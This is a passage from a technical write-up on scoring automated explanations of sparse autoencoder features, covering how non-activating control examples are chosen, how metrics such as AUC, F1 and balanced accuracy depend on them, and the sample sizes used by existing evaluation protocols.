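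When an evaluator pools whole corpora, the mixes change together, which makes it harder to tell whether a ranking is safe. Adding a collection of computer code, for example, adds both activating examples and controls from code. Suppose that a judge using explanation A gives a confidence of 90% to activating code, 80% to other code, 40% to activating prose and 30% to other prose. A's AUC is 1 within each corpus. In an equal pool of the two, activating prose always ranks below non-activating code, so one of the four kinds of pair scores 0 and the AUC falls to 0.75. An explanation B that scores 0.80 on every kind of pair has a lower AUC than A in each corpus but a higher AUC in the pool.

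Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that checking every mixture of all but one of the groups can still miss such a reversal. They also looked for reversals in published data comparing 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one method won on all four sets but lost on some mixture of them, though some of those mixtures may never occur in practice. In a study of image classification, 15 comparisons had the same winner in every family of image corruption, and all 15 kept that winner in every mixture.

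### The ratio of activating examples to controls

The formulas so far contain the shares of each kind but not the number of controls. Some metrics depend on that number as well. Let $r$ be the number of controls per activating example, and write Se for sensitivity. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{Se}}{\mathrm{Se} + r(1-\mathrm{Sp})}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{Se} + r\,\mathrm{Sp}}{1+r}.$$

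Accuracy here is plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Many papers also report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Se}}{1 + \mathrm{Se} + r(1-\mathrm{Sp})}.$$

All three change with $r$. Sensitivity and specificity don't, because each is calculated within one group, and neither does balanced accuracy, which is their average. AUC compares one activating example with one control at a time, so its expected value doesn't depend on the size of each group.

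Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example in which sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90. When the proportion of positives falls from one half to one in a thousand, precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016. Accuracy rises slightly, from 0.850 to 0.900, and balanced accuracy remains at 0.850. Average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, also depends on the proportion of positives. In another of their examples, it falls from 0.884 to 0.354 while the AUC stays at 0.866.

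The ratio of activating examples to controls can reverse a ranking even if the kind of control stays the same. Suppose every control contains "stop", and compare EleutherAI's ratio of 50 to 20 with SAEBench's 4 to 10.

| Activating examples : controls | F1, broad / narrow | Accuracy, broad / narrow | Balanced accuracy, broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 20 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.75 |
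| 10 : 10 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.75 |
| 4 : 10 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.29 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.75 |

F1 and accuracy both favor the broad explanation at the first ratio and the narrow one at the last, even though only the number of controls changed. This is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy, which is the same at all three ratios.

But balanced accuracy has a weakness that F1 doesn't share. Consider all 10,000 excerpts in their natural proportions, with 9,999 controls per activating example. The broad explanation predicts that the feature fires on ten excerpts and is right about one, so its precision is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18. The narrow explanation's F1 is still 0.67. F1 therefore favors the narrow explanation on the same random controls that give the broad one a balanced accuracy of 0.9995. (Plain accuracy is no help here. An explanation that never predicts firing scores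 0.9999, ahead of the broad explanation's 0.9991.)

The metrics disagree because they weight mistakes differently. In balanced accuracy, missing the one activating excerpt lowers the score as much as wrongly flagging all 9,999 others. In F1, one miss lowers the score as much as one false positive. F1 also ignores correct rejections, so adding controls that are obviously unrelated to "stop" raises balanced accuracy but leaves F1 unchanged. Baygin and colleagues show this in a table where F1 stays at 0.900 as correct rejections increase from 0 to 10,000.

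The general case shows how this depends on the rarity of the feature. Suppose a feature fires on a share $a$ of all excerpts, and an explanation covers all of these plus enough others to make it $m$ times too broad. On random controls, its balanced accuracy falls short of 1 by

$$\frac{(m-1)\,a}{2(1-a)},$$

while its F1 at the natural ratio is $2/(m+1)$. As the feature gets rarer, the loss in balanced accuracy shrinks toward zero for any fixed $m$, but F1 doesn't change. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that overly broad explanations become a more severe problem as SAEs grow and their features get sparser and more specific. For balanced accuracy on random controls, the formula gives one reason why.

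Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested this effect on 18 metrics. They started with a simulated neuron and a description that matched it exactly, and then damaged the description in two ways. To make it too broad, they doubled the number of inputs it covered by adding random ones. To make it too narrow, they removed half of the inputs it covered at random. For a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, the score fell by these amounts:

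| Metric | Twice too broad | Half missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.0008 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The formula gives the same 0.0005 for balanced accuracy. Actual neurons in image and language models showed a similar pattern. Making the description too broad lowered F1 by more than 0.001 for over 99% of the neurons, but lowered balanced accuracy by that much for only 54% and AUC for 59%. Replacing the random extra inputs with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", gave essentially the same results.

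Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on balanced accuracy or AUC alone. That is right for random controls, but the choice of controls also matters. If half of the controls are inputs that the broad description wrongly covers, its balanced accuracy falls by 0.25, as much as the narrow one's. Changing the sample can also make a metric fail when it otherwise works. With all inputs included, the correlation between description and activation penalised descriptions equally for being too broad or too narrow. When the researchers scored it on 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, the penalty for being twice as broad as it should be fell from 0.15 to 0.0002. That sample resembles the one Cunningham and colleagues used for simulation scoring.

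The practical difference between the metrics may also be smaller than these tests suggest. In a further comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct descriptions they knew to measure how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and AUC 0.77. Most of the incorrect descriptions belonged to other neurons, and a metric can score those low without being sensitive to breadth. Sensitivity to breadth matters more when an evaluator compares two explanations of the same feature that are both roughly right.

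### Restoring the natural mix

Since the ratio enters the formulas only through $r$, an evaluator can measure sensitivity and specificity on a convenient test set and calculate precision or F1 for another ratio afterwards. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes doing this with a fixed reference ratio, so that results from different datasets become comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this approach to match SAE features to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Some tags are much more common than others, which makes ordinary F1 scores for different tags hard to compare. They therefore multiply the number of false positives by

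$$\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts that carry the tag and $\pi_0$ is the reference share, which they set at one in a thousand. They report that their results were particularly sensitive to the choice of $\pi_0$. Calibration makes the ratio the same for every tag, but somebody still has to decide what it should be.

Recalculating precision for the natural ratio also doesn't correct for the kind of controls used. Suppose an evaluator scores the broad explanation on controls that all contain "stop" and then adjusts for the natural ratio of 9,999 to 1. The recalculated precision is 0.0001, but the true precision in the corpus is 0.10, because the calculation treats every excerpt in the corpus as if it contained "stop".

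Weighting each control corrects this bias. The weight is the share of the target population that the control's kind makes up, divided by that kind's share of the control set. In a set with 50 controls that contain "stop" and 50 that don't, excerpts with "stop" make up 50% of the set but 0.09% of non-activating text, so each gets a weight of 0.0018. Each of the others gets a weight of about 1.998. The weighted specificity is 0.9991, the same as for random controls, and at the natural ratio this gives the correct precision of 0.10. Even before weighting, the same 100 controls show that the explanation fails on every excerpt in which "stop" appears without activating the feature, which 100 random controls would probably not show.

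In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply a more refined version to neurons in image models, with paid human raters as judges. They give a higher selection probability to images that strongly activate the neuron and that an automatic model rates as matching the description. They then weight each answer by the image's probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual selection probability. This estimated the correlation over the whole dataset about as accurately as uniform sampling, with about 1/30 as many images.

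Weighting works only if the evaluator knows how common each kind of control is. Counting excerpts that contain "stop" is easy, and sampling with known probabilities provides the needed weights. Estimating what share of ordinary text resembles a few hand-picked excerpts is much harder.

### When the judge's answers are graded

In the "stop" example, a perfect judge gives only two answers. A judge that states its confidence can also score lower on hard examples because it is less sure about them. Medical statisticians have a formula for this case.

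Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, consider a measurement that follows a normal distribution among people with a disease and another among people without it. If the means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the difference between a random patient from each group is also normal, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2$. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

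$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose both groups have the same spread $\sigma$, and let $\beta$ be the amount by which the log-odds of disease rise with each unit of the measurement. For normal groups of equal spread, $\beta = (\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma^2$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

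With $\beta = 1$, spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2 give AUCs of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92. A wider spread makes the groups easier to separate because, with $\beta$ fixed, the distance between the means grows with the square of the spread, from 0.25 to 1 to 4. A more varied population contains more people who are clearly ill or clearly well.

We can apply this to a judge by converting each stated confidence $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A value of $\beta = 1$ then means that the odds of the feature firing rise exactly as fast as the judge's stated odds. With equal numbers of activating examples and controls and symmetrical groups, a spread of 0.5 puts the middle of the control group at a confidence of about 47% and the middle of the activating group at about 53%. With a spread of 2, they are at about 12% and 88%. The judge is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so 70% of the excerpts it rates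 at 70% activate the feature. Its AUC is 0.64 with the smaller spread and 0.92 with the larger one only because the first set of excerpts has many more borderline cases.

A low AUC on hard examples can therefore have two causes. If the spread has narrowed while $\beta$ has stayed the same, the judge is rightly unsure about doubtful excerpts, and the explanation may be no worse than before. With the broad "stop" explanation, $\beta$ falls instead. The judge is confident that the feature fires on an excerpt about bus stops, and it is wrong, so high confidence no longer goes with a high chance of firing. Evaluators can't distinguish these causes from AUC alone, but they can by checking how often the feature fires at each level of confidence.

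The equal-spread formula describes a change in the whole set of excerpts. An evaluator who replaces only the controls needs the general version, because the scores of the activating examples stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge's log-odds for activating examples have a mean of 2 and a spread of 1. Random controls with a mean of −4 and a spread of 2 give an AUC of 0.996. Near controls with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 give 0.76. An equal mixture of the two gives 0.88, the weighted average of their AUCs.

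Austin and Steyerberg checked their formulas against data from 9,298 patients hospitalised with a heart attack. Age alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759. The general formula gave 0.760, but the equal-spread version gave 0.790. For a model with more than 30 predictors, whose combined output is closer to a normal distribution, the actual AUC was 0.853 and the formulas gave 0.849 and 0.855. In simulations where the measurement was normal in the whole population, both versions were very accurate up to a predicted AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9 and less accurate above that. A good explanation can easily score above this range on random controls.

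The measurement doesn't have to be normal, as long as some transformation makes it normal in both groups. A language-model judge may not meet even this weaker condition, because no transformation can turn answers that cluster at a few round numbers into a smooth curve. The formula is therefore better for roughly estimating how much a change in difficulty could move an AUC than for correcting an actual score. By contrast, the weighted averages hold for any distribution of answers, provided the judge's answer to an excerpt doesn't depend on the other excerpts in the set. A judge that reads five excerpts at a time, as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, may not quite meet that condition.

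## Deciding what counts as a non-activating example

Before drawing controls, an evaluator needs to decide how low the feature's activation must be, and over how much text, for an example to count as a control. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that includes how researchers selected their activating examples, but not how they defined a control.

### How low the activation must be

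Under the strictest rule, text counts as non-activating only if the feature's activation is exactly zero, but SAEs differ in when they set a feature to zero. A basic SAE does so when the encoder gives the feature a negative value. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any lower value to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features for each token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature in a TopK SAE can drop to zero just because other features score higher, even if the evidence for it is still there.

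An evaluator who checks activations before applying the cut-off can distinguish near misses, where the feature activates below the cut-off, from text unrelated to the feature. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took 20 activating excerpts for each feature, 10 controls with zero activation, and 10 controls whose highest activation fell below the cut-off. With explanations written from ordinary corpus text, the judge correctly rejected 91% of the two kinds of control combined.

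Other rules leave a gap between activating and non-activating examples. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) labels an audio segment positive if the neuron's activation is at least 60% of its maximum, and negative if it is at most 20%. If the maximum is 10, a segment at 2 is negative even though the neuron responds weakly to it, and a segment at 4 belongs to neither group. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes its activating examples only from the upper half of the activation range. *DECODE* (2026) divides the range into four quantiles and takes five examples from each, so it includes weak activations.

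Discarding weakly activating text makes the judge's task easier. De Schamphelaere and colleagues divided each feature's activating examples into four bands of strength. The judge recognised 37% of the examples in the weakest band, compared with 71% of all activating examples. If the bands are weighted equally, leaving out the weakest would raise sensitivity from 71% to about 82% and balanced accuracy from 0.81 to about 0.87. Medical tests look better for the same reason when a study excludes people near the diagnostic threshold. An evaluator can reasonably exclude weak activations if the explanation is meant to cover only strong ones, but the score then applies only to strong activations.

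### One token or a whole excerpt

Fuzzing labels individual tokens, so a token on which the feature does not fire can serve as a control even if the feature fires on the next word. A control in detection is normally an excerpt in which the feature never fires, because the label applies to the whole excerpt. Paulo and colleagues note that an explanation that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can therefore score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

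The length of the excerpt affects which texts qualify. If a feature fires independently on each token with probability $q$, an excerpt of $L$ tokens contains no activations with probability $(1-q)^L$. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. The features that reappeared in nearly every SAE fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens. At that rate, 87% of 32-token excerpts would qualify as controls, but only 57% of 128-token excerpts. Real activations cluster, so the true shares are higher. Longer excerpts can make the controls easier to tell apart from activating examples, because an article on the feature's topic will probably activate it somewhere within 128 tokens and be excluded.

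Shortening a passage can change a feature's activation on a word, because that activation depends on the text before the word. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, recorded activations on 128-token passages and then kept only ten tokens on either side of the activating one. They dropped every feature that fired on fewer than 90% of its own shortened examples, which removed 51% of features in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% in SAEs with about a million. A label recorded on the full passage can therefore be wrong for the excerpt that the judge sees. Evaluators can avoid this by running the model again on exactly that excerpt.

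### What mislabelled controls do to the score

Under any of these rules, the control set can include text that belongs with the activating examples. The feature may have fired just below the cut-off or just outside the excerpt, or the evaluator may not have checked whether it fired.

Suppose a share $c$ of the controls really activate the feature and look like the other activating examples. The control set is then a mixture of two kinds, and the observed AUC is the weighted average of their AUCs. For the genuine controls, that is the true AUC. For the mislabelled ones it is one half, because both texts in each pair come from the same group:

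$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{obs}} = (1-c)\,\mathrm{AUC} + \frac{c}{2}.$$

If the true AUC is 0.90 and 40% of the controls are mislabelled, the evaluator observes 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simpler form,

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-c)\left(\mathrm{AUC} - \tfrac12\right),$$

so mislabelling shrinks the explanation's lead over guessing by the factor $1-c$. Balanced accuracy shrinks in the same way.

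*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives this result for fields such as molecular biology, where experiments can confirm that a protein has a function but rarely that it lacks one. Researchers therefore treat unconfirmed cases as negatives, although some are positive. The paper also covers the case where both sets contain mislabeled examples. If a share $d$ of the supposed activating examples don't activate the feature, the factor becomes $1-c-d$.

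Solving for $c$ shows how much mislabelling it would take to explain a given fall:

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{obs}}}{\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac12}.$$

Suppose an explanation has an AUC of 0.95 on random controls and 0.65 on near controls. Mislabelling could account for the whole fall only if two thirds of the near controls were really activating examples (0.30 / 0.45). For a fall from 0.90 to 0.86, the share would be only 10%. The evaluator can estimate the actual share by checking a sample of the controls. If 20% of the near controls in the first case are mislabelled, the corrected AUC is (0.65 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 0.69, so most of the fall remains.

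This problem barely affects random controls. If a feature fires in 1% of excerpts and the evaluator doesn't check whether it fires on the controls, a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.896. Near controls are much more likely to be affected because the evaluator picks them for their resemblance to activating text. This is especially a concern in experiments that take controls from text on which a neighbouring feature fires.

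The formula assumes that the mislabelled controls look like typical activating examples. Often they will activate the feature only weakly, and the judge tends to rank such examples lower. If typical activating examples rank above them 70% of the time, the observed AUC in the first example is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82 instead of 0.74. It would then take more mislabelling to explain the same fall in AUC.

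### Features that miss their own concept

A feature can also fail to activate on text that contains the concept it seems to represent. One cause is *feature absorption*, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered in *A is for Absorption* by testing whether SAE features track the first letter of a word.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length one, both present on the word "short". An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs the input with two activations of 1, for an activation penalty of $2\lambda$. But because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can instead have its "short" feature point along the sum of the two directions. That feature alone reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors an SAE whose "starts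 with S" feature does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most words that begin with S and predicts the first letter with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting this second feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that points towards "starts with S".

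They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and their measure probably understates it because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines "full absorption" as cases where the main features are below 10⁻⁸ and another feature supplies at least 40% of the first-letter signal.

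Absorption can badly distort a score on near controls. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that might fire on 95% of tokens beginning with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. The explanation "words beginning with S" is then correct for 95% of these words. But if an evaluator wants controls that begin with S, they must all come from the 5% that the feature misses. The judge answers "yes" to every activating example and every control, so the AUC is 0.50.

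### Measuring feature sensitivity

*Feature sensitivity* is how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles its activating examples. It is a property of the feature, unlike sensitivity, which describes the judge's answers. Tian and colleagues measured it without an explanation. They gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's score is the share of those texts on which it fires.

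Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, also trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 had enough examples and still fired on the shortened versions. Most of these had high feature sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Eight features scored above 0.9 on interpretability and had a feature sensitivity of zero.

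Three of those eight zeros may be artefacts, because the generated texts began with the words that should have set off the feature, leaving no context before them. Ten texts are also a small sample, since a feature that fires on a quarter of similar texts would fire on none of the ten about 6% of the time. The zeros are therefore good evidence of low feature sensitivity but don't show that these features never fire on new text.

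The wider finding is better supported. In a blinded check, annotators compared new texts with a feature's activating examples. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. Average feature sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages cover only features that passed the shortening check, so they may not hold for features that depend on longer contexts.

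A feature can have a high interpretability score but low sensitivity because the activating examples used for scoring usually come from text where the feature is known to fire. The random controls rarely contain the concept, so they rarely include cases where the feature fails to fire on it.

Huang and colleagues found one way such misses arise. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features remained active in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. Features that had only just made it into the top *k* dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above the cut-off. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered feature sensitivity for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the number of features in the SAE made little difference. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that feature sensitivity fell in larger SAEs and rose when more features were active at once. The studies used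 different SAEs and kinds of new text, and Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations before applying the SAE, so it isn't clear which of these factors matters in general.

### Is the explanation too broad or the feature unreliable?

When a control fits the explanation but the feature does not activate, the simplest reading is that the explanation is too broad. Sometimes a better explanation fixes this. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an AI agent revised the explanation of a feature that at first seemed to respond both to "added" and to words about supplements. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed the explanation to words for adding something, such as "append" and "bolt on", and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The feature's failure to activate on "supplementary" was consistent with the new explanation, which scored 1.000 on the test of which inputs activate the feature.

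Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility in their own results, since some features may track exact wording that a paraphrase changes. A feature that responds to a particular substring, for example, should stop activating when a paraphrase removes it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 39% of explanations mentioned substrings among features that rarely reappeared when they retrained the SAE, compared with 11% among features that nearly always reappeared.

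Absorption is the strongest case for blaming the feature. The model has the information that "short" begins with S, but a different feature carries it. Narrowing the explanation to "words beginning with S, except *short*" would fix one error, but the remaining exceptions might follow no pattern. Tian and colleagues avoid explanations because a test that relies on one may not distinguish a poor description from a feature that fails to fire where it should.

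An evaluator can separate the two readings by testing whether the silence is predictable:

1. Run the model again on each disputed excerpt and read the activation before any cut-off. Set aside near misses, which may change sides under a slightly different threshold.
2. Give an explainer some of the remaining silent excerpts alongside activating ones, and ask for a narrower explanation that separates them.
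3. Score that explanation on new excerpts of both kinds, including words and phrases that the explainer has not seen.

If the narrower explanation works on the new excerpts, the old one was too broad. For the "stop" feature, "*stop* after a negation" would correctly exclude new excerpts about bus stops and stop signs. If the narrower explanation fails, the feature is probably unreliable. The new excerpts need to include unseen words, because "except *short*" will work on any number of new sentences containing "short" and still fail on the next missing word.

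A failure is weaker evidence than a success, since the explainer may have missed a pattern. The annotators' ratings help rule out obvious patterns, but each rating concerned a single new text, so the annotators could have missed a rule visible only across many non-activating texts.

Checking whether the model represents the concept elsewhere helps find the cause, but it can't settle the dispute alone. Chanin and colleagues' method would show that the information "starts with S" is present in "short" and carried by another feature. A similar check could find that another feature carries the word "stop" in an excerpt about bus stops, even though the "don't stop" feature correctly doesn't activate there.

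In a comparison of explainers, a low score may mean that the explanation is too broad, in which case a better explainer can raise it. It may also mean that the feature has arbitrary gaps, so that every short explanation of it loses points on the same controls. Searches for text that stops a feature from activating will find those gaps however good the explanation is.

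## Random controls and what they can detect

The simplest way to get controls is to draw them at random from the text the evaluator has defined as non-activating. Most protocols do this, with between 5 and 100 controls per feature. Samples of that size can expose an explanation that wrongly fits a lot of ordinary text, but they will usually miss one that is wrong only about a rare word.

### How current protocols draw their examples

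Simulation scoring uses a "top-and-random" mix of sequences. OpenAI's scoring set for each neuron contains the five sequences on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones. A predictor can do fairly well on such a set given only which sequences are the top five. Chen showed this on 400 of the neurons with a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the top five sequences and 0 for every other token. The rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which was given the explanation but not told which sequences were the top ones.

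For detection, EleutherAI replaced the top sequences with five activating examples from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and added twenty random controls. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 activating examples and 100 random controls. By default, EleutherAI's current library, Delphi, records activations over the first 10 million tokens of a corpus. Its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, doesn't give a standard number of controls, so papers that use Delphi need to state theirs. An optional setting selects controls similar to the activating examples, but it also shows non-activating text to the explainer, so a change in score could come from either.

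*Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes SAEBench's procedure. For each feature, the software takes 12 excerpts around the strongest activations, 7 weaker ones drawn with probability proportional to activation, and 10 random ones. The explainer gets 15 of the 19 activating excerpts. The judge gets the other four and the ten random ones, shuffled together, and picks those it predicts will activate the feature.

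Neuronpedia states that its fuzzing score uses 100 activating examples and 100 controls. Chen found only 20 activating examples and 5 controls in the runs stored for GPT-2 features. With five controls, a single false positive lowers specificity from 1.0 to 0.8 and balanced accuracy by 0.10.

| Protocol | Activating examples | Controls | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, simulation | 5 strongest sequences | 5 random sequences, plus inactive tokens in the top 5 | Correlation |
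| EleutherAI 2024, detection | 50, from all tenths of the range | 20 random | Balanced accuracy |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, from all tenths of the range | 100 random | Accuracy |
| SAEBench | 2 strongest, 2 weaker | 10 random | Accuracy |
| Neuronpedia, stated settings | 100, from all tenths of the range | 100 with random marks | Balanced accuracy |
| Neuronpedia, stored GPT-2 runs | 20 | 5 with random marks | Balanced accuracy |

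### Why random controls are useful

Specificity measured on random controls is an unbiased estimate of specificity on the corpus they were drawn from, and its margin of error can be calculated with standard formulas. Results from other kinds of control need to be weighted before they can be used to estimate specificity on the corpus.

The estimate applies only to the corpus in question. When Paulo and colleagues ran one SAE over 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2, 30% of its features fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the training data, 15% fired that rarely. The same explanation can therefore have a different precision on each corpus even if it describes the feature equally well on both.

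Random controls also don't require a measure of similarity. To find near controls with Delphi, for example, an evaluator has to choose a model that converts text into vectors, and a different model might select different excerpts. If two teams draw random controls from the same corpus and use the same judge, they should get the same specificity, apart from random variation.

Random controls are good at exposing explanations that are badly wrong. When Paulo and colleagues gave the judge random explanations, the median detection score was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the real ones. Random controls can also expose overly broad explanations when the text they wrongly cover is common. One explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details about it, usually in formal writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, partly because the judge marked non-activating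 sentences containing such verbs as matches. Verbs like "is" are so common that even a small random sample contains many of them.

### How many controls it takes to catch a broad explanation

Suppose an explanation wrongly covers a share $f$ of all non-activating text, and the judge applies it perfectly. The probability that $n$ random controls include at least one of those excerpts is

$$1-(1-f)^n .$$

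Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives approximately $3/f$. The last row of the table uses the broad explanation "the word *stop*", which wrongly covers 9 of every 9,999 non-activating excerpts.

| Share wrongly covered | 5 controls | 10 controls | 20 controls | 100 controls | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
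| 0.09% ("stop") | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 8.6% | 3,327 |

With 20 controls, the evaluator has about a 2% chance of seeing the broad explanation fail, and will otherwise report a specificity of 1.0.

EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision." Paulo and colleagues explain that most features fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so random non-activating text is very diverse and seldom contains the token a given feature fires on. Such text therefore can't show whether the feature fires on that token only in a certain context or wherever the token appears.

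A judge can also get a perfect result on a small sample and still have a high false-positive rate. If it makes no mistakes on 20 controls, the 95% upper limit on its true false-positive rate is 14%, and with 100 controls the limit is still 3%. For a feature that fires on one excerpt in 10,000, a rate of 3% would mean roughly 300 false positives for every activating excerpt.

When nearly every explanation has a specificity close to 1, scores differ mostly because of sensitivity. Chen rescored the stored GPT-2 fuzzing items with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and got an average balanced accuracy of 0.861. The judge correctly rejected about 97% of the controls, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.75. Making an explanation broader can then improve its score, because sensitivity can rise with almost no loss of specificity. This depends partly on the judge. Gemma 3 27B rejected only 87% of the controls,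 so its specificity still had room to vary.

### Precision in ordinary text

The broad "stop" explanation has a balanced accuracy of 0.9995 on random controls but a precision of only 10% in ordinary text. It would be wrong nine times out of ten if used to find text that activates the feature, but it would rarely mislead someone who only wanted to know whether the feature is inactive on a typical excerpt.

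An evaluator can't measure this precision on the test set. With 50 activating examples and 20 random controls, the expected number of false positives is 0.018, so the test precision will nearly always be 100%. The two precisions differ mainly because activating examples make up 71% of the test set but only 0.01% of the corpus.

Recalculating precision for the natural ratio doesn't solve the problem with a sample this small. If none of the 20 controls contains "stop", the estimated specificity is 1 and the recalculated precision is 100%. If one of them does, the estimated specificity is 0.95 and the recalculated precision is 0.2%. No possible result comes close to the true figure of 10%. With 100 controls, a single one containing "stop" lowers the estimate from 100% to 1%.

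The required sample size follows from the same arithmetic. Let $r$ be the number of non-activating excerpts per activating one in the corpus, and suppose the explanation has a sensitivity of 1. To show with 95% confidence that its precision is at least $P$, the evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3rP}{1-P}$$

random controls without a single false positive. For a feature that fires on one excerpt in 10,000, that is about 3,300 controls for a precision of 10%, 30,000 for 50% and 270,000 for 90%.

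Some evidence indicates that low precision is common. EleutherAI gave a language model 300 explanations and asked it to write ten texts that fit each one. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests that the explanations may have left out necessary context or that the model may have written poor examples. The result therefore can't show how imprecise the explanations were.

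### The choice of activating examples

Scoring an explanation only on the strongest activations can hide its failures on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the strongest activations with explanations written from the whole range. Those written from the strongest activations had higher specificity but lower sensitivity, and their sensitivity fell faster as the activations got weaker. On average, they scored lower on both detection and fuzzing. The researchers could see this pattern only because they had taken ten test examples from each tenth of the range.

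That ranking may also depend on the random controls. Explanations written from strong activations have the advantage of being more specific, but specificity barely raises scores when the controls are random. Paulo and colleagues warn that explanations written from the whole range of activations can be too broad. With controls that resemble the activating examples, the gap between the two kinds of explanation could shrink or even reverse.

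An explanation may not need to cover weak activations. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to what the feature seems to represent, especially in SAEs with fewer features. But Paulo and Belrose asked people and a language model, without giving them an explanation, to find the one excerpt in a group that did not belong with a feature's activating examples. Accuracy was lower when the examples came from the weakest tenths, but still clearly above the 20% expected from guessing, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75%. Weak activations of those features evidently follow a recognisable pattern, so it makes sense to test whether the explanation captures it. Reporting sensitivity separately for each tenth lets readers decide how much weight to give weak activations.

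### Larger samples and cheaper judges

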